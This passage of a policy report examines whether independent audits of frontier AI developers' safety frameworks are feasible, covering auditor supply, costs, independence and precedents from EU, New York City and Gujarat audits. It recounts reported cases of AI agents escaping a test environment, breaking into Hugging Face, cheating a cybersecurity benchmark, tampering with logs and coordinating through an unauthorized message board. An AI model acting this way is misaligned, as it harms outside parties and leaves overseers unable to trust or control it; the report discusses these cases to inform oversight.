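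Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. A little evidence supports OpenAI's side. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added the word "probably". One reader's hedge is weak evidence, but it was written ten months before the dispute over this model began.

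The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no firm threshold. It also wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It added that a US government testing center had seen the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks.

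The two sides disagreed mainly about what the framework meant, and much less about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards for this model, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company fell short.

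### Would an auditor have settled it?

An auditor would first have had to establish which document was legally binding. In February, Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under California law. In July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), she called the same framework voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of severe harm uses figures close to SB 53's. If that was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework might not have violated the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still have applied.

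An auditor with access to internal records could then have answered questions that outsiders could not. Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group's meetings might have shown whether the group adopted OpenAI's reading before approving the model, or whether staff noticed the ambiguity only when they wrote the safety report. Usage records would have shown how widely employees were using the model. These facts bear on whether OpenAI acted in good faith.

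An audit would not have settled what OpenAI's framework required. The auditor would have read the same wording as everyone else and could have found a violation, accepted OpenAI's interpretation, or reported that the provision was too unclear to judge. The audit clause that legislators deleted from SB 53 would have called for auditors to report such unclear provisions. That report would have been most useful before the dispute, because OpenAI could have fixed the wording before a model reached the High level. But SB 53 had been in effect for only about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, so even an annual audit starting in January would probably have come too late. A court could give a binding interpretation, but only if the Attorney General sued.

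An auditor might have had an easier job after July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said its February model lacked. If he is right, the framework required misalignment safeguards for these models even under OpenAI's reading, and an auditor could have checked whether those safeguards existed.

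The July incident also raised a new question about whether the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and others thought they had. But Johnston acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was not clear that the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

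### What officials have done

California's Attorney General has not said publicly whether the state is investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. In February, the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

On August 4, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law, in connection with the Hugging Face break-in (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The letter is not a lawsuit, and it relied on "facts already in the public record". Those facts included accounts from four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests. An auditor with access to OpenAI could have checked those accounts against the company's records.

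### Are disclosure, liability and whistleblowing enough?

The argument for relying on them is that a published promise lets anyone look for a violation, at no cost to the state. This can work quickly. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the press reported the allegation within a week of the model's release. Public documents also exposed an apparent violation by xAI in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test of honesty. A week later, the company released a model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but readers could compare the two figures and judge that defense for themselves.

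Supporters of this approach can also argue that employees know more than any visiting auditor, that California's burden of proof favors employees who face retaliation, and that a company caught lying faces public embarrassment as well as a penalty. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. His argument applies to setting detailed requirements by law, but not to auditing whether a company keeps its own promises.

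Without an audit, outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. Critics could challenge OpenAI in February partly because it had published a note about the ambiguous wording and admitted the limits of its monitoring. A less candid company might have described its safeguards in general terms and attracted less attention. The ban on misleading statements discourages this, but it is hard to enforce without evidence from inside the company.

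The Midas Project, an outside group, had no way to check Google's answers about safety evaluations of the updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini model. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test in February 2026, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then said that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. An auditor could have asked to see the additional evaluations and their dates.

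The penalties may also be too small to deter violations that are unlikely to be caught. Gallagher contrasts SB 53's $1 million maximum with a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI. A company could be fined for several violations, but even a total of $10 million might cost it less than delaying a major release.

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as bypassing another company's security controls (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had lobbied against the bill the year before, and an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said tougher rules could also hold back its competitors. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover a break-in that causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the proposal would address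 that gap. Monitoring would also leave more evidence inside the company, but an outsider would still need a legal right to see it.

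## Are there enough auditors, and what would an audit cost?

Enough people probably have the skills to check each year whether the largest AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. Organizations with the right mix of skills are scarcer, because professional audit firms know little about frontier models and the groups that do understand them have little experience of compliance auditing. An audit that checks more than the developer's own statements might cost $1 million or more, according to a rough published estimate. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

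### Technical evaluators

Technical evaluators test what AI models can do and how they behave. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources. The whole field probably had a few hundred full-time employees, though it may have grown since.

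The two government institutes have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level. METR also read the unredacted version of another safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The 2026 New York bill to restore audits would give verifiers a similar task.

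But most of this work is model evaluation. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes only days. The pilots with the deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of gave outsiders little beyond the models, some of the models' written reasoning, limited internal documentation, company attestations and one staff interview. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluation firms had never conducted a compliance review.

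Some of these people may not be available for hire either. Illinois can't order a British or federal agency to audit a developer, and those agencies have their own priorities. Europe also competes for the same evaluators, because developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in

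The best recent example of what evaluators can do inside a company is the review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked on site at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If all three came every day, they spent 18 person-days there, plus any time on analysis and writing elsewhere.

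In that time, they learned that the AI agents had taken less than four hours to develop a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents were taking (Greenblatt 2026, a summary with the same title). The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, though each was supposedly working in its own sealed-off environment. An outsider testing OpenAI's public products could not have discovered any of this.

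OpenAI had some influence over the review. According to Redwood Research (2026), which also published the investigators' report, OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13, although the report covers events from June 26. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes, which is helpful, but readers have to take METR's word for it. One critic complained online that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation.

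According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need deep access to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. A compliance auditor would have the easier job of finding out which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for these models and looking for evidence that staff had put them in place before the test began. Six days might be enough for that, but not for checking a year of promises about every model.

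### Accounting and certification firms

The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) each employ more than 200,000 people worldwide, far more than the evaluators do. Between them, they audited the accounts of every S&P 500 company in 2017, and they also check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Homewood and colleagues rate them high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. These ratings are judgments, but they are consistent with the firms' histories.

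Frontier developers already use conventional auditors for information security. Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and some leading developers commission SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. An auditor who has checked who can open a customer database could use much the same method to check who can copy model weights, but would need different knowledge to judge whether a developer's test for biological-weapons assistance was the one it promised in its framework.

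These firms have published little about any audit of a frontier safety framework. One supporter of audits claimed in a 2025 online discussion that Deloitte had helped Anthropic audit its Claude 4 models, but did not describe the work. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission reviews of whether they were following their frameworks.

The Big Four accounting firms could hire AI specialists but may not want to. Homewood and colleagues point out that the market for these audits might be too small to interest the firms, which might also see a risk to their reputations. A firm that found a developer compliant a month before a disaster could lose far more business than the audit had brought in.

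### Specialist auditors

Several small firms already specialize in auditing AI, but mostly not frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a bill to register AI auditors, names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI. It attributes the growth of such firms largely to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. In August 2025, still only a handful of companies audited automated decision tools for their makers, according to Miller's *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy* (2025).

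A hiring-tool auditor typically checks whether the software scores groups of applicants differently. This work gives auditors experience in turning a legal requirement into a test, but not in examining an unreleased model that might help someone attack a power grid. Homewood and colleagues rate AI audit firms as medium on most criteria but low on handling sensitive information, because the firms' usual clients don't need the security that banks or defense contractors do.

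Security auditors such as NCC Group, IOActive and Mandiant are used to searching for weaknesses in sensitive systems but have little experience with frontier AI. Google owns Mandiant, so Google's competitors might not want Mandiant examining their defenses. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, so Mandiant could hardly audit Google either.

Law firms could also conduct audits. They know how to interview witnesses and investigate a company, and attorney-client privilege can keep their findings confidential. That confidentiality may reassure a developer, but it is poorly suited to an audit meant to inform the state or the public.

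### Combining their skills

Since no group can do everything, Homewood and colleagues suggest that firms work together. An accounting firm could lead the audit, keep the records and sign the report, while an evaluator checks the technical tests as a subcontractor. This costs more to set up, and each firm might blame the other for a missed violation, so one of them needs to take responsibility for the whole report. They describe three versions of a compliance review:

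| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes, signed statements | Also internal reports, process records and staff interviews | Also system logs, direct observation and technical tests |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
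| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

In the earlier example, a manager releases a model without its promised test. The minimalist review would probably miss the violation, because the organization chart would still show a testing team and an executive might sign a statement that testing took place. In the more ambitious review, the auditor would ask for the internal test report and interview the testers. The comprehensive review could also uncover the manager's messages, or a log showing that nobody ran the test.

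The middle version is closest to what Illinois requires, since auditors there must have access to everything reasonably necessary. It is also feasible with existing organizations, since accounting firms already hire outside experts as subcontractors and evaluators already work with developers.

Employees who know when an annual review is coming may follow the rules more carefully for a few weeks, a problem that more staff would not fix. Auditors can reduce it by choosing releases at random from the whole year and asking for records made at the time. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of systems that change often. They favor annual or semiannual reviews mainly for things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture.

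### How much work would the audits be?

Neither California's nor Illinois's law names the companies it covers, and developers often don't publish how much computing power they use for training. A starting point is the seven developers whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compare with the state laws: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Counting affiliates, as the laws do, all seven have revenue above $500 million. It is less clear whether all of them have trained their own models with more than 10^26 operations. A few others, such as Nvidia or a large Chinese company, may have passed both thresholds or may soon. A reasonable estimate is eight covered developers, with a range of five to 12.

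The time each audit would take is also uncertain, so the table below shows a central case and a high case. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten subjects. Homewood and colleagues give an example in which an auditor checks one objective through five controls. The central case assumes one objective per subject, for a total of 50 controls, and the high case assumes three objectives per subject. The other figures are assumptions made for this estimate.

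| | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Controls to check | 50 | 150 |
| Auditor days for each control | 3 | 3 |
| Major releases in the year | 4 | 8 |
| Extra auditor days for each release | 15 | 25 |
| Days for planning, arranging access and writing the report | 60 | 150 |
| Total auditor days for each developer | 270 | 800 |
| Number of developers | 8 | 12 |
| Full-time auditors needed, at 220 working days a year | About 10 | About 44 |

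Three days for each control is plausible for routine checks. If a framework requires two managers to approve every transfer of model weights, an auditor might spend one day getting the transfer log and the approvals, another checking a sample of transfers against the approvals, and a third asking staff about any gaps and writing up the result. The extra days for each release would let an evaluator rerun a few of the company's tests and confirm that it tested the right version.

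In the central case, the audits would need about ten full-time people, or roughly 3 percent of a field of 300. The high case would be much harder to staff because it would need 44 people, more than half of METR and Apollo's combined staff even at the top of their estimated ranges. Even in the central case, auditors would need about 39 people at once if all eight developers wanted their audits in the same three months. Illinois could avoid that by staggering the deadlines.

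The estimate assumes that developers keep good records. An auditor might need much longer if test results were scattered across several teams, or if the framework was so vague that someone first had to work out what the developer had promised.

Brundage and colleagues similarly think that auditors could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels by drawing on the wider pool of talent, including academic researchers, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels everywhere. The shortage is therefore a good argument against requiring continuous, fraud-proof inspection of every developer now, but a poor one against a yearly compliance audit of about eight companies.

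### Too few clients

A market with eight clients would be easy to staff but bad for auditors' independence. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is at risk if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same amount would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent, which would leave one of the eight for all other auditors.

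If four specialist firms instead had two clients each, a firm that lost one after a harsh report would lose half its audit income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier auditors may struggle to stay under the usual limits on income from a single client, and suggest that a higher limit might be necessary. Auditors could also take on other clients, but selling advice to the developers they audit would create a new conflict of interest.

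Losing a $1 million fee would matter little to the Big Four, but they may already audit a developer's accounts or sell it consulting, and those contracts may be worth more than the safety audit. A firm that offends the developer could lose all of that income.

Evaluators depend on developers for fees and for access to future models, which they need for their research. A developer could withhold that access after an unfavorable report. An audit law would help by giving the auditor a right to see the necessary materials, but only while the developer kept hiring that auditor.

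Auditors' staff may also have conflicts of interest. Many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may find their shares hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose any they hold. Former employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. California's bill to register auditors proposed stricter employment rules, including a 12-month wait before auditors could take a job with a company they had audited, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

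The most direct solution is for the state to choose the auditors and charge developers a fee. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if an auditor misses a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues discuss both options but recommend neither, because there is little evidence on how well either works. They wanted progress on new payment methods by the end of 2026, before the industry grows and becomes harder to change.

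### Missing standards

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to mandatory AI audits in 2025 because it said the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a robust framework for auditors' conduct, and enough resources. Its objections were to audits of private-sector AI systems in general, not to audits of frontier developers in particular. Comments to California's working group raised some of the same problems.

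The first two objections are stronger than the third. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, agree that frontier AI has no auditing criteria that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. The Illinois act refers auditors to generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet settled those standards for frontier AI audits.

A compliance auditor can find the promises to check in the developer's framework, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If a company made 4,000 transfers of model weights in a year, one auditor might check 40 and another 400. Auditors also need a shared standard for when a violation is serious enough to count against "substantial" compliance. Without such rules, a developer could choose the least demanding auditor.

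Some evaluators have started to write standards. Eight organizations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and limits on their access, and to accept no pay that depends on the result. It also calls for them to choose their own methods instead of merely confirming the company's results. These are good rules for conduct, but they don't cover how to check a safety framework.

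Professional rules also need someone to enforce them. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program for auditors and an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The AI oversight body could repeat part of an audit with the same access to see whether it got the same result, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. If the body published the results of these checks, it would be easier to tell how many good auditors there are.

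### Access, liability and insurance

Besides the security risks described earlier, developers may worry that an auditor who works for several competitors will carry ideas from one to another. Export controls may also prevent some foreign staff from seeing certain information. Auditors can address much of this by working on the developer's premises or on computers it monitors, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

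Newer technology may eventually help auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that processes data inside protected hardware, so the evaluator can't copy the model and the company can't see the test questions. They have used it only on small models that were not in commercial use. A compliance audit can start without this technology, because most of its evidence comes from records and interviews.

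Auditors can find it harder to get access to people than to files. Employees may hide problems because they fear their managers, want a model to launch on time, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions about what staff may tell the auditor. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do.

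Liability might deter some auditors even if they have the staff. A developer could sue over a critical report that hurt its sales or share price. After a disaster, victims might argue that the auditor should have found the problem. A nonprofit with 30 employees could not pay damages on the scale of the harms these laws address, so it might reasonably refuse to audit the most dangerous systems.

Limited legal protection for careful, good-faith work would make auditing more attractive, but complete protection would remove a reason to be careful. If developers could also escape liability by passing an audit, victims might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protection to depend on following good practice, and warn against freeing both the developer and the auditor from liability.

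Insurance could cover some of the risk, but insurers have little data for pricing it, and some have started to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. If those exclusions spread to auditors' professional insurance, small firms might be unable to accept the work. Audits could help solve this problem over time by giving insurers better information. For the first few years, a state may need to cap auditors' liability or accept that only large firms will bid.

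### What would an audit cost?

Brundage and colleagues give rough prices, with "very high uncertainty", for the assurance levels they propose. The last column compares these prices with the lowest revenue at which a company could fall under the Illinois audit duty.

| Assurance level | Estimated cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a few weeks to a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | 0.06 to 0.12 percent |
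| 2: several months, with internal records and interviews | About $1 million or more | About 0.2 percent or more |
| 3 and 4: continuous access and specialized checks | Several million dollars a year | 1 percent if the cost is $5 million |

These are estimates, not fees that developers have paid. Several of the paper's contributors belong to organizations that could earn money from audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions, so they might have a reason to make audits look affordable. But the estimate for level 2 is similar to the one from the staffing calculation above. If auditors charge $3,000 to $5,000 a day, which is another assumption, 270 days would cost about $0.8 million to $1.4 million, and the high case of 800 days would cost $2.4 million to $4 million.

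Financial audits can cost much more. The energy company Enron paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing, which suggests that large companies can pay audit fees well above $1 million. But a financial audit covers every important part of a large company's accounts, so Enron's fee is a poor guide to the cost of checking a safety framework.

A developer would also pay for its own staff's time. Lawyers would check which documents the auditor could see, engineers would find the records, and managers would sit for interviews. If that time cost as much as the auditor's fee, a $1 million audit would cost $2 million in total, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company and 0.02 percent for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. A developer could save some money by appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests and by checking its own compliance before the audit.

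Trade associations complained about the cost of audits in California and New York, but the objections described earlier gave no figures. Unless these estimates are too low by a factor of ten or more, the price of an audit should not seriously burden a company that meets the Illinois revenue threshold. Delays and leaks of confidential information are more reasonable worries, because either could cost a developer far more than the audit.

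The low cost is a problem for auditors, because eight audits at $1 million each would bring in only $8 million a year for the whole market. That would be a lot for a small evaluator, but an accounting firm might not train a large team for it.

### Who would pay if the thresholds fell?

A $1 million audit would cost a smaller developer with $20 million in revenue 5 percent of that revenue. A developer with no sales, which SB 1047 and New York's original bill could have covered, would have to pay with its investors' money. Homewood and colleagues warn that compliance reviews may cost smaller developers too much, since some of the work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one.

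Low revenue does not make a model safe, though. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling its systems to businesses or even releasing them. A developer like that could build a very powerful model while earning too little to meet the Illinois threshold. The public would then bear the risk of safety practices that nobody outside the company had checked.

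A lower threshold would also give auditors more clients and make them less dependent on each one. With 30 developers, an auditor could have ten clients and still leave 20 for its competitors. But at 270 days of work per audit, the audits would require about 37 full-time people instead of ten, so the state would have to allow more time for training.

Legislators could save smaller companies money by requiring only a level 1 audit from them, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a compliance audit. They could instead keep the audit thorough and have the state pay the auditors, using fees charged to developers in proportion to revenue. The largest companies would then cover almost the whole cost, and a start-up would pay little for the same audit.

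## What happened where other laws required independent audits?

Audit mandates elsewhere have usually attracted auditors, and auditors paid by the companies they check have found violations, but the audits have not been reliable. In the European Union, auditors found many breaches of specific duties but rarely criticized how platforms handled their largest risks. In New York City, few employers posted an audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors routinely reported false pollution readings until researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

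These cases test two claims behind the proposals for frontier audits. The first is that requiring audits by law will create a market for them, as the California committee argued when it gave auditors until 2030 to prepare for SB 53. The second is that auditors will report a client's faults even though the client pays them.

### Europe's audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company hires the auditor, who checks its compliance with duties that range from answering complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as disinformation. Under Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific improvements.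 The company must publish the report. The audit must give "reasonable" assurance, not merely "limited", according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

Nineteen services published their first DSA audit reports in late 2024. Auditors had assessed them against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. Reliable fee figures are hard to find, so these audits are little help in estimating what a frontier audit would cost.

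KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The second round covers 23 services, four of them audited for the first time.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinions on individual obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

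A service could comply with most of its duties and still receive a negative overall opinion. Sources count the negative opinions differently. KPMG's 84 percent is about 16 of the 19 services in the first round, while *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG staff in Compact, gives 18 because it includes opinions that were only partly unfavorable.

The platforms paid the auditors, but many of their findings were specific faults. One duty requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In the 2025 reports, 43 percent of the opinions on that duty were negative. Auditors also found that some platforms made people log in before they could report illegal content, and that some were slow to tell the police about suspected threats to life.

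Negative opinions fell by almost half, perhaps because platforms fixed the problems or because auditors became more lenient. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is partly assessing its own work. But the results do not suggest general leniency, because negative opinions on notifying people of decisions rose from 15 percent to 43 percent, while those on manipulative design fell from about 26 percent to 5 percent.

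Wikipedia used the same auditor in both rounds. It received no negative opinions in the first, but in the second it had the largest share of negative opinions of any service. KPMG's method may exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the act and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article. Still, the auditor was willing to criticize a client that had already rehired it.

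### Where the European auditors held back

Auditors were much more cautious about systemic risks. The act requires platforms to assess the risks their services pose to matters such as public health and civic debate, take reasonable measures against those risks, and keep the documents behind the assessments. In 2025, 87 percent of opinions on keeping the documents were positive, and auditors reached a conclusion for every service. On the duty to assess the risks, only 32 percent were positive. Another 45 percent were positive with comments, 5 percent were negative, and auditors reached no conclusion in the remaining 18 percent.

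In the first round, X was the only platform to receive a negative opinion on systemic risk. According to Albert, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a response. They did not say whether the platform had found the right risks or done enough about them. For example, the act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer rules for when to do this assessment, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had one.

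In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) attributes much of this caution to missing criteria. To check whether a platform suspends people who "frequently" post illegal content, an auditor has to decide what "frequently" means. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the law's wording and added the company's own definition, where one existed. Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

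This approach can miss an obvious violation. Large platforms must offer users a feed that is not based on their personal profile. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but campaigners complained that the option did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had tested the platforms widely, for example by sending a large number of reports to see what happened. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms. Even the platforms' published statistics received limited scrutiny. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

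One can defend the auditors, because the law was new and any threshold they chose might have differed from the regulator's. But the consulting firm FTI did more when it audited X. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were in "clear, plain" language, and it disclosed the benchmark it used.

Auditors also skipped duties that the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, was already investigating. These were the duties most likely to have been broken. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. An accounting industry group had advised this because the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suggests that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel argues that Article 37 does not permit these gaps, and notes that EY reported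 that Facebook cooperated fully.

### How X replaced its auditor

Contrary to the accounting firms' advice, FTI judged X on duties that were under investigation. It found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce that assessment.

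X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO for the second audit. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. KPMG's study records no negative opinions on any of X's individual obligations that year, but BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

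Albert infers that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. X's motive is unproven, and X may have fixed some of the faults that FTI found. But other auditors could see that the most critical firm among them had lost its client. AliExpress was the only other service among the original 19 to change auditors.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It had opened that investigation in 2023, before the first audit report, so the fine does not show that the audits worked. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, and it is unclear how much it uses the auditors' work.

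### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent and compare results by race and sex. The main measure is the "impact ratio". If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can use a tool with a much lower ratio as long as it publishes the audit.

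For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that only 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper uses the term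 "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

The published results also looked too good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers had good reason to hide a bad result, because job applicants and federal regulators could use it as evidence of discrimination. The city's own penalties came to at most $547,500 a year, and an employer was unlikely to face them. Auditors may well have found real bias that the public never learned about, because their clients decided whether to post the results.

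Enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. A job applicant would rarely know that an employer had used a tool without an audit. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's reviewers examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to the compliance blog RiskTemplate (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer had not disclosed its use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

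### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false reports.

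Hardly anyone trusted the reports. The regulator thought they were inaccurate, so it gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them. Auditors usually charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that they often did not take them.

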